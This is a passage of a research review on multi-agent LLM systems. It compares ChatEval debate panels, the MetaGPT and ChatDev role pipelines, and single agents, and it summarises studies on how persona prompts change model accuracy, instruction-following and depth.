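Panels can also do slightly better than single judges. In *PersonaArena* (2026), which evaluates how well models play characters, the results of a debate among several judges correlated at 0.683 with human ratings, compared with 0.669 for the better of two single judges.

### ChatEval's consistency as a judge

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatEval on its original task of comparing answers, using a panel of a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. The study measured consistency rather than agreement with people, by counting how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. In the easy set, six models of very different ability answered each question. In the hard set, one model wrote all six answers, so they differed only subtly.

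| Model | Set | One judge, verdict only | One judge, with explanation | ChatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | 12.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 38.6% | 38.8% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Easy | 18.0% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard | 64.9% | 41.3% | 51.8% |

ChatEval was less consistent than a single judge in every case but one, the larger model on the hard set. In that case, the panel was more consistent than a single judge that had to answer without explaining its reasons, but less consistent than one that could explain its verdict. The panel was also less consistent than the single judge when it held one round of discussion instead of two, when the referees spoke simultaneously, and when a member of the public replaced the psychologist.

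These figures don't directly measure accuracy, because a judge can be consistently wrong. But Feng and colleagues found that, across thirteen models, less consistent judges also made more errors on questions with known answers.

One ChatEval transcript shows how a panel can go wrong. The question concerns tektites, natural glass formed by meteorite impacts. Alice speaks first and falsely claims that no evidence links the Chicxulub impact to tektites, so the answer mentioning that link must be wrong. Bob, the psychologist, accepts this and praises the other answer's clarity. Carol, the scientist, also accepts it, and the panel unanimously picks the worse answer. Carol's role was the best suited to catching the error, but all three referees ran on the same model, and being called a scientist did not make Carol check the claim.

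### The 2025 re-test on questions with right answers

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatEval and four other debate methods with single agents on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It used four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. ChatEval was designed to judge answers, but here its referees had to answer questions themselves, so the study tested debate in general.

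The main baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, which tells one agent to reason step by step. ChatEval significantly outperformed it in at most 15% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o mini, ChatEval scored higher on only one of the nine benchmarks and tied on another. On HumanEval, a programming test, the panel solved 71.8% of problems, compared with 78.1% for the single agent.

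How well ChatEval appears to perform depends heavily on the baseline. It beat GPT-4o mini on seven of the nine benchmarks when the model answered directly, without being told to reason step by step. A researcher who used only this baseline would have concluded that the panel worked well.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the changes ChatEval's panel made to the single agent's direct answers. The panel corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong. Adding agents or rounds rarely helped the debate methods outperform the baseline.

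The unsuitable roles may have contributed. The panel was made up of the general public, the critic and the scientist, and the general public was still described as "looking for updates on the investigation" while solving mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues did not test ChatEval with better-fitting roles, so the effect of this wording is unknown.

### Different roles or different models

Zhang and colleagues tested variety in the models rather than in the roles by choosing at random between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent spoke. They tried this with ChatEval and Society of Minds, a simpler debate method whose agents all have the same prompt and no roles. The table gives average scores over the nine benchmarks. The averages for the step-by-step rows were calculated for this report from the published scores.

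| Set-up | GPT-4o mini only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, step by step | 77.0 | – |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| ChatEval, step by step | 77.2 | – |
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Society of Minds, step by step | 78.2 | 79.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing GPT and Llama models improved ChatEval by 4.0% over the average of the GPT-only and Llama-only panels. The gain over the better of those two panels was only 0.3 points. A single GPT-4o mini agent told to reason step by step scored higher than any mixed debate without that instruction.

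Society of Minds gained more than ChatEval from mixing two models. It uses no roles, yet with step-by-step reasoning it had the best average in the table. Most of the benefit came from questions that only one of the two models could answer. On those questions the debate could use that model's correct answer, which giving the same model a new role description can't guarantee. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ChatEval's more complicated design makes it harder to combine the models' strengths.

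Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern for judging. Panels of three different models that voted without debating or playing roles were slightly more consistent than their best member. On the easy set, for instance, 11.6% of the verdicts from a panel of weaker models changed with the order of the answers, compared with 13.3% for its best member.

However, using different models does not cancel out the effect of a harmful role. When Song and colleagues gave the strict and lenient roles to different models, the error depended on which model had which role, but no mixed pair beat the best single judge. On the essays, the best mixed pair had an error of 0.639 points, compared with 0.528 for Gemma 3 27B judging alone.

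## Role pipelines in software work compared with a single agent

The agents in a role pipeline do different jobs in a fixed order, each starting from what the previous one produced, unlike ChatEval's referees, which all do the same job. MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, apply this idea to software by copying how a small company works. Both are based on the standard operating procedure, a written routine that sets out the steps of a job, their order and what each must produce.

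### MetaGPT's line of documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, define five roles. Each role prompt contains a name, a profile, a goal and constraints.

| Role | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Requirements, user stories and a survey of competing products |
| Architect | The requirements | A list of files, data structures and interfaces |
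| Project manager | The design | A separate task for each code file |
| Engineer | The tasks, design and requirements | Code |
| Quality assurance engineer | The code | Tests and bug fixes |

The agents exchange documents instead of chatting. Each one publishes its work to a shared pool and reads only the kinds of document its role needs. It starts once all of those have arrived. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code. After writing code, the engineer writes and runs tests for it and tries up to three times to fix any errors.

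In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python program for drawing images. The product manager writes user stories, such as choosing any colour on the screen, and compares five existing products. The architect picks Tkinter, Python's standard toolkit for windows and buttons, and plans four files. The engineer writes the code for a button in one of these files, which opens a colour chooser and stores the chosen colour. The quality assurance engineer writes tests to check that the colour starts as black and can change to white.

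The published documents don't quite match the request. The requirements and the design describe a colour meter, which shows the colour values under the mouse pointer, while the final screenshot shows a drawing program. The appendix probably combines documents from two runs. The example still illustrates a risk of working this way, because an architect who works mainly from the requirements document is unlikely to notice that it describes the wrong product, and here the architect wrote that the requirement was clear. The tests wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because they only check the colour chooser. As printed, they would also stop with an error, since the line that imports the colour chooser is disabled.

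### ChatDev's chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into five subtasks: design, coding, code completion, review and testing. The roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Two agents handle each subtask through conversation, with one giving instructions and the other working out a solution. Their prompts are modelled on CAMEL's.

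For a request to build a game such as Gomoku, the first pair agrees on a design. The programmer writes a first version and fills in any functions left as placeholders. The reviewer reads the code and points out problems such as missing imports or endless loops. Finally, the tester runs the program and reports the error messages to the programmer. A conversation ends after ten rounds or after two revisions that leave the code unchanged. Only the agreed result passes to the next phase, which keeps the agents' histories short.

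Unlike CAMEL, ChatDev lets the solving agent ask for a detail, such as the exact name of a missing library, before it answers a vague instruction. Without this step, ChatDev's overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309.

### The original results

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev with GPT-3.5 on 1,200 software descriptions. They compared it with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step.

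| System | Programs without placeholders | Programs that run | Similarity to request | Overall quality | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 50.2% | 35.8% | 0.789 | 0.142 | 7,183 |
| MetaGPT | 48.3% | 41.5% | 0.760 | 0.152 | 29,279 |
| ChatDev | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.802 | 0.395 | 22,949 |

Overall quality is the product of the three preceding columns, none of which measures whether the program behaves correctly. A Gomoku game that opens normally but never recognises a winner could still score well. ChatDev also had a testing phase, while GPT-Engineer had only one step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the roles from the effect of running the program and fixing its errors.

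Hong and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They graded how well each program ran on a scale of 1 to 4 across seven software tasks, and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 to ChatDev's 2.25. Each team found its own system well ahead, and the two teams used different tasks and measures, so neither ranking reliably shows which pipeline is better.

MetaGPT's best-known result is solving 85.9% of HumanEval problems with GPT-4. Hong and colleagues compared this with a published score of 67% for GPT-4 alone, which suggests a gain of 19 points. But in their appendix, they report that GPT-4 alone averaged 81.2% when ordinary software extracted the code from its replies. They also report that running and correcting the code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score. Without that feature, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7%, half a point above GPT-4 alone, which is a difference of less than one problem out of 164.

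Nearly all of MetaGPT's advantage on HumanEval therefore seems to have come from running the code. The benchmark isn't a good test of the other roles, though, because each problem requires only a single short function, which leaves a product manager or architect little to do.

### What happened when roles were removed

Hong and colleagues also tested MetaGPT with fewer roles, on two larger tasks.

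| Roles | How well the program ran (1–4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team did much better than the engineer alone and cost about 50% more. But the comparison used only two tasks, and each extra role also added a document and more model calls. A better baseline would have been one engineer who wrote the requirements, design and task list before coding.

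Qian and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing the role descriptions from every agent's system prompt. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and the overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221. No other change they tested lowered quality as much. When the agents kept their roles but stopped after the first draft, 77% of programs ran.

This is the strongest evidence for roles in either paper, but some of the role descriptions also contained instructions about the product. One described a programmer who preferred graphical interfaces, and without that description the programmer wrote command-line programs. Another asked the reviewer to look carefully for bugs, and without that request the reviewer gave only general feedback. A prompt could include both instructions without mentioning a job title. The result also comes from GPT-3.5, which may have needed such instructions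 more than later models do.

### One agent working through the same steps

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that multi-agent teams often have more tools, more retrieved text or longer transcripts than the single agents they are compared with, so a higher score may come from the extra information. They cite experiments from Xu and colleagues' *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) as evidence that simpler single agents often do as well.

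Xu and colleagues had one agent play every role in turn. In MetaGPT, this would mean giving one agent the product manager's prompt, then adding the architect's prompt to the same conversation, and so on. In their theoretical argument, a model b receives the role prompt p and the history h at step t, and draws a message from the distribution b(· | p, h). If one agent receives the same p and h at every step, its messages come from the same distribution as the team's. This assumes that the tools behave predictably and that the order of steps depends only on what the agents have seen.

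In practice, separate agents may see only part of the history, while a single conversation keeps all of it. Xu and colleagues therefore tested the idea with GPT-4o mini. Their pipelines came from AFlow and OneFlow, programs that search for good prompts and steps for a given type of task. The table shows the results on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems.

| Set-up | HumanEval | MBPP | Cost of both |
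|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, thinking step by step | 90.3% | 73.3% | – |
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1% | 78.8% | $0.59 |
| AFlow, one agent | 91.1% | 78.8% | $0.48 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6% | 81.1% | $0.10 |
| OneFlow, one agent | 92.1% | 81.4% | $0.08 |

On the programming benchmark MBPP, the designed pipelines beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by about 5 to 8 points whether one agent or several carried out the steps, so the gain came from the procedure rather than from dividing it among agents. Outside programming, a single agent matched the multi-agent pipelines less closely. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, AFlow's score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 when one agent did all the work.

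The lower costs come from caching, which lets a model reuse its computation on text it has already processed. Xu and colleagues estimated these savings for GPT-4o mini instead of measuring them. They also ran AFlow on Qwen3-8B, an open model whose cache they could control. A single agent scored 90.5% on HumanEval, compared with 86.8% for separate calls, and took about the same time.

### Later comparisons on newer models

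MetaGPT's advantage over a single agent shrank as models improved. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both on HumanEval with Gemini 2.0 Flash. MetaGPT solved 93.2% of the problems and the single agent solved 90.2%, a difference of about five problems. MetaGPT used about five times as many input tokens and 3.5 times as many output tokens.

Another software team, with an analyst, a coder and a tester, originally beat a single agent by 16 points on MBPP, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash its lead was 1.2 points. Gao and colleagues found that the analyst and tester sometimes raised so many unlikely special cases that the coder failed a problem a single agent could solve.

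Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on longer tasks, using the same tools and task prompts and matching the average number of reasoning tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix reported problems in real software, a single agent fixed 52.2% of the problems and the teams fixed between 44.4% and 51.1%, averaged over eight models. Across all six benchmarks, a team with a central coordinator took about 28 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent.

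These results are better evidence about coordination than about roles, because the teams differed in who could communicate with whom, not in roles like MetaGPT's. Each combination of model and team was also tested on only 20 SWE-bench problems, so individual scores could easily be off by 20 points. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* adds that Kim and colleagues don't describe enforcing a token limit during each run.

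Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule matched 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked in software and command-line work. However, the effect behind the rule was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

MetaGPT and ChatDev use fixed workflows, but by 2026 many coding teams had a lead agent that divided the work during the run. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The agents had to build whole programs or libraries and could not see the tests used for scoring. On randomly chosen tasks, a lead agent with helpers passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the tests than a single agent, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.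 When both had spent the same amount, the single agent did at least as well.

A team can still outperform a single agent at equal cost. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports an optimisation task on an AMD MI350X graphics processor in which both used Opus 5.5 and spent $300. The team achieved a 2.13-fold speed-up and the single agent achieved 1.65-fold. In another test, on Mac computers, their results were close after spending $200, but the team took about 8 hours and the single agent took 20.

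On balance, this evidence favours trying one agent first. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, likewise concluded that coordination overhead often cancels the benefits of a team, although only two of those papers were mainly about coordination.

### Computation, checking and separate contexts

When a pipeline does beat one agent, part of the gain may come from its extra model calls. Holding the total budget fixed removes that advantage but creates a problem for the team. *PACE* (2026) expresses this as a formula for the tokens available to each call:

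B_eff = max(0, (B − ΣCₖ) / (K × T))

B is the total token budget, K the number of agents and T the number of rounds. Cₖ is the overhead for agent k, including its system prompt, role header and message history. Suppose five agents, each with an overhead of 2,000 tokens, work for two rounds on a budget of 50,000. Each call then has (50,000 − 10,000) / 10 = 4,000 tokens for reasoning. A single agent making one call with the same overhead would have 48,000. Ten short calls can still be more useful than one long one, so the formula doesn't predict accuracy.

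The result also depends on whether the token budget counts all tokens or only written ones. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. An equal limit on all tokens would therefore mostly penalise a team for rereading the same prompts, while a limit on written tokens would leave most of that rereading uncounted.

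Checking explains part of the teams' advantage over a single agent in Lyu and colleagues' study. One hard task was to rebuild a database tool, with a working copy of the original available for comparison. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests, while a team's program passed 77%. When the single agent was told to explore the original program's commands and outputs before writing code, its score rose to 75%, at a fraction of the team's cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent scored 88% without that instruction, and adding helpers raised the score by only 2 points.

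Separate contexts can either lose information or remove distractions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* makes the case for keeping everything together. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message written from it. The message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context did:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In MetaGPT, an architect who reads only the requirements document can't recover a detail that the product manager left out. The 2026 paper concludes that one agent with the full context should do at least as well as agents that pass summaries, if it makes the best possible use of that context. The inequality covers only messages derived from C, so it doesn't cover new information such as a test result, though a single agent can run the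 test too.

Real models don't always use a long context well. Lyu and colleagues ran single agents for many hours on three hard tasks and found that the agents kept making small edits with little improvement. In every comparison, a new session with the same files but an empty conversation made faster early progress than a resumed session. The new session had the same job as the old one, so this benefit of separate contexts does not depend on roles.

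Lyu and colleagues also observed that teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. On one task where the single agent put nearly all its code in one file, the team did clearly better even at equal cost. Where the single agent divided its code into modules, the team did only slightly better or did worse.

### Tasks that suit a fixed pipeline

Designing a pipeline in advance is most likely to be worth the effort when similar tasks recur, the steps are known, each step's output can be checked, and every agent has the tools its step requires. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

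OneFlow offers some evidence that a reusable procedure is more valuable when tasks recur. For each benchmark, it tried up to 20 designs on a fifth of the problems before choosing one. That search is worthwhile only if many similar problems follow. The chosen procedure raised the MBPP score by about 8 points but the HumanEval score by less than 2, so even a reusable procedure may add little where one agent already does well. General pipelines also have limits. Qian and colleagues recommend ChatDev more for prototypes than for complex applications, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that MetaGPT lacked agents and visual tools for interface work.

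Dividing work into roles can lower performance even when the steps are known. Kim and colleagues tested agents on crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where one agent could make a stone wall in three actions: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Single agents succeeded on 56.8% of these tasks, compared with 17.0% to 34.6% for teams.

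In the same study, the success rate on financial analysis rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. Separate agents could study news, company filings and operations before the coordinator combined their findings. Steps therefore need to be substantial and fairly independent to justify handing them to different agents. The result is better evidence for dividing research among specialists than for a strict sequence like MetaGPT's, in which each agent waits for the previous one.

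The evidence is strongest for the value of checkable outputs. ChatDev's testing phase raised the share of runnable programs from 81% to 88%. Letting MetaGPT's engineer run its code reduced manual corrections from an average of 2.25 per program to 0.83. But a single agent can run the same checks, so checkable outputs are more an advantage of software work in general than of separate roles. Running code also checks only part of a pipeline, because a requirements document that describes a colour meter instead of a drawing program produces no error message.

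Hong and colleagues let MetaGPT's engineer run code because agents in earlier versions had missed errors when they reviewed code only by reading it. The improvement came from giving an existing role a suitable tool. Neither MetaGPT's nor ChatDev's ablations moved a tool from one role to another, so they don't show whether tools work better when divided among specialists.

Dividing tools or instructions among agents may help when one agent would have too many to choose from. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced teams with one agent that selected from a library of skills, which performed similarly with far fewer tokens and less delay. Selection became unreliable once the library grew past a certain size, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse. Narrow roles could reduce that confusion by giving each agent fewer options, but arranging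 the skills in a hierarchy also helped the single agent.

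## What a role description changes in a model's answers

Telling a model "you are a cardiologist" can change which facts it mentions, how it organises them and its tone, but does not change its knowledge or tools. To separate this effect from the effects of teamwork, researchers test a single model on the same task with and without a role.

### How role text reaches the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, using an operation called attention to draw information from the earlier text, including the role description. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports that some layers turn the role words into richer internal representations, which attention layers in the middle of the network then use to shape the answer.

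Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied how a role and a task combine in three small open models. Xu recorded a model's internal state, h, for four prompts: a neutral role with a neutral task (BB), a specific role only (XB), a specific task only (BY), and both (XY). Subtracting the neutral state gives the effect of each:

Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB

Near the start of the answer, in the early and middle layers, Δ_XY was close to Δ_X + Δ_Y, so the role acts there roughly like an adjustment added to the task.

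The rest of the answer depends on the role text remaining in the prompt. Xu checked answers from 24 combinations of role and task for words typical of the role, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. These words appeared in 16 answers with the role text and in one without it. When Xu kept the text but subtracted the role's effect at a single point in the network, 15 answers still contained them, presumably because the model could attend to the role description again. The test counted vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether the answers were better.

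### The same tasks with and without a role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured the quality of answers on realistic tasks. They collected chatbot conversations in which users had assigned a role, then made two versions of each request that differed only in the role phrase, such as "as a data scientist". Both versions had the same one to three constraints, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. A simulated user continued most conversations to five turns. It had the same instructions in both versions but responded to what the model had written, so later turns could diverge.

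Software checked the constraints. A model judge assessed other qualities by answering yes-or-no questions written for each task without reference to the role. The share of passes became a score from 1 to 5. The table shows each result first without the role, then with it.

| Model | Answers meeting all constraints | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | 2.56 → 3.55 | 4.63 → 4.51 |
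| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | 2.84 → 3.76 | 4.70 → 4.62 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | 2.93 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.74 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | 3.24 → 4.20 | 4.78 → 4.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | 3.45 → 3.83 | 4.88 → 4.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.78 → 4.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.72 → 4.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | 1.99 → 2.04 | 4.80 → 4.76 |

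Instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. It fell most for constraints on the body of the answer, such as required or banned words and length limits, and for fixed closing phrases. It fell less for titles and section labels.

One user asked for a search pattern that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and explanatory notes, which contained four commas. One note said that the pattern had no commas, as instructed. Longer answers give a model more chances to break such an instruction, but the effect of the role hardly changed when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length.

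Expert depth measures whether an answer sets sensible priorities and deals with trade-offs and unusual cases. Adding a role description clearly raised it in six models and hardly changed it in the other two. GPT-5.4's score rose by 7.7% of the 5-point maximum, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 0.2%. The role description also made plans, code and other products more complete in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

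Adding a role improved a model's answer to a request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic machine-learning pipeline. As a data scientist, it chose methods suited to rare cases and warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The words "data scientist" don't contain that medical knowledge, so the model must have had it already.

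The judge in this study, Qwen3.5-397B, was also the simulated user and one of the models under test. To check for bias, Ji and colleagues had three models from other companies rescore 200 pairs of its answers. All three gave higher scores for expert depth to the answers written with the role, by margins ranging from 0.05 points with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's scores for the correctness of statements about the subject were also slightly higher with the role, but those from GPT-5.4 and Claude were slightly lower. The evidence that roles add expert depth is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

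### Measuring unsupported detail

The last column of the table covers specific claims about the world, such as statistics, citations, named institutions and quotations. An answer loses marks for making such a claim without support from the prompt or the conversation. The judge does not look anything up, so a real citation from the model's memory can count against the answer as much as an invented one.

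The average changes are small, and two models improved slightly. But when the judge compared answers directly, it preferred the version with the role on this measure in only 22% to 36% of cases, across the six models compared this way. Among the Qwen models, the average difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Since the role made the answers longer, this suggests that roles produce more unsupported claims mainly by producing more text.

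Both effects appeared when a user asked for a detailed medical case study, including references to images. The model refused when it had no role, but as a "medical researcher" it wrote a full report with X-ray measurements, then added unsupported citations and the signature of a doctor at a named medical centre. The score for expert depth rose from 1 to 5, while the score for avoiding unsupported detail fell from 5 to 2.6. In a team, another agent could treat such details as fact.

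### Expert titles, names and favourite colours

Questions with known answers avoid the difficulty of judging quality. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They began by setting out how a role *should* affect accuracy. If M(p, T) is a model's score on task T with role p, and ∅ means no role, the advantage of a role is

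Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

This leads to three requirements.

| Requirement | Roles tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise advantage: a relevant expert should do at least as well as no role | Experts in the task's subject, or in a field chosen for each question | Met on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and kind of expert |
| Robustness: irrelevant details should make no difference | Twelve names and six favourite colours | Significant effects on 14% to 59% of tasks |
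| Fidelity: relevant attributes should affect accuracy in the expected order | Levels of education, closeness to the subject and degree of specialisation | Average gains of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points per level |

An expertise advantage of zero meets the first requirement, so a high success rate doesn't mean that expert roles usually helped. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, with a fairly specialised expert chosen for each question. It never did significantly worse than with no role, but it improved on only 37% of tasks. With very specialised experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

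Irrelevant details did more damage than one might expect, in some cases lowering accuracy by almost 30 points. The robustness measure is severe because it takes the worst result among all the names or colours:

Rob(T) = min Adv(p, T), over all irrelevant roles p

The worst of twelve would tend to fall below the baseline even if names caused only random variation. But in a separate regression, which didn't select the worst case, names and colours also significantly lowered accuracy. This matters for existing teams because MetaGPT gives each agent a name and ChatEval calls its referees Alice, Bob and Carol.

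Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes, and having them answer first without a role and then revise the answer with one. These methods made the two largest models more robust but tended to lower the accuracy of the smaller ones.

The results for education suggest a limit to what roles can do. The largest Llama and Gemma models often did worse when described as less educated. But telling a model that it has a degree can't give it knowledge it lacks, even though telling it that it is uneducated can make it leave out knowledge it has.

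In an earlier paper, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions, using open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. No role gave significantly better accuracy than using no role. Matching the role to the subject, such as giving legal questions to a lawyer, raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points compared with an unrelated role.

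Zheng and colleagues found a large improvement when they chose the best role for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 attempts at a question with four options, at least one is likely to be right by luck. Methods that chose a role in advance did little better than picking one at random, and for Qwen2.5 72B they did worse.

### When the role competes with the facts

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that the effect of a role depends on when the model learned the relevant ability. Models acquire most factual knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Later training teaches them to follow instructions, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests. They argue that a role strengthens the behaviour learned in later training but can interfere with recalling facts.

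On MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice questions that Zheng and colleagues drew on, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks scored out of 10, expert roles lowered scores for coding by 0.65 points and for mathematics by 0.10, but raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60. Assigning the role of safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%, and longer descriptions helped more.

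The split between factual recall and trained behaviour is less clear in some models. Expert roles lowered Mistral 7B's scores in all eight categories of open-ended task, including writing and information extraction. With Llama 3.1 8B, the matching expert role cut accuracy on social-science questions from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so lost knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The role may also have disrupted the form of the answers or biased the model towards certain options.

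In models trained to reason at length, however, almost any role, related or not, improved reasoning, coding and science answers, probably because the extra text prompted more reasoning. Hu and colleagues tested small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may differ in today's strongest models.

They used their findings to build PRISM, a method that trains a model to apply role-like behaviour only where it helps. The model answers practice questions with and without an expert role and compares the answers itself. A small add-on is trained on the cases where the role gave the better answer, and a gate turns the add-on on or off for each new question. With Qwen2.5 7B, PRISM left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 71.7% and raised the overall score across all tests from 71.8 to 73.5. Adding the matching expert role without PRISM gave an overall score of 72.2.

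### Why the results differ by task

Even within one profession, a role's effect depends on the kind of question. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions. With a specialist role chosen for each question, its average score for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The overall average hardly changed. The role helped slightly when people wanted advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and hurt when they wanted a concept explained, such as how interest rates affect inflation.

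In medical triage, a role can shift a model's decisions without adding expertise. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases.

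The emergency cases were patients with a suspected stroke or similar attack. A role that made the models more likely to recommend emergency care would score well on these patients and badly on milder cases, even if the models got no better at telling the two apart. Adding "bold" or "cautious" to the physician role did not reliably control this tendency. The cautious physician recommended emergency care more often than the bold one in some models and less often in others.

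| Type of task | Typical effect of an expert role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual multiple-choice questions | No gain, or a loss | Zheng and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Mathematics and coding | Mixed, depending on the model and role | Luz de Araujo and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Professional advice and detailed plans | More depth, with more unsupported claims in longer answers | Ji and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues |
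| Plain explanations | Less clear | Xiao and colleagues |
| Exact constraints on wording or length | Large losses | Ji and colleagues |
| Judgements about urgency | Better or worse, depending on the cases | Abdullahi and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. A change of emphasis rarely helps a model find the one correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a role can have more influence on an open request, where the model decides what to cover. Language models used as judges may also give higher scores to the longer, more technical answers that roles tend to produce, although in Ji's study expert depth still rose when the two answers were of similar length.

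The wording of the role matters too. Luz de Araujo typically described an expert in a single phrase, such as "an expert in math", which seldom reduced performance. Some of Hu's descriptions were much longer, and the longest reduced performance on factual questions the most. The studies also used different models and tests, so length probably doesn't fully explain the difference in their results.

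### Using role prompts in a team

These findings support using a role to point an agent towards a specific concern. A reviewer can be more useful if its prompt makes it look for security faults or missing cases, as long as the model can recognise them. Stating the concern directly is probably safer than relying on a job title to suggest it. However, the single-model studies, like the ChatDev and ChatEval tests, don't show what a title contributes on its own, because they mostly compare a role with no role rather than with the same concerns written as plain instructions.

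The loss in instruction-following could cause problems in a pipeline. CAMEL's solving agent must end each message with "Next request.", and a fixed closing phrase is among the constraints for which compliance fell most in Ji's experiment. An agent may write a more thoughtful design document but leave out a required term or exceed a length limit that the next step depends on. The harness can check such requirements and prompt the agent to correct its output. A second model call without a role could also put the finished content into the required form, though these studies did not test that option.

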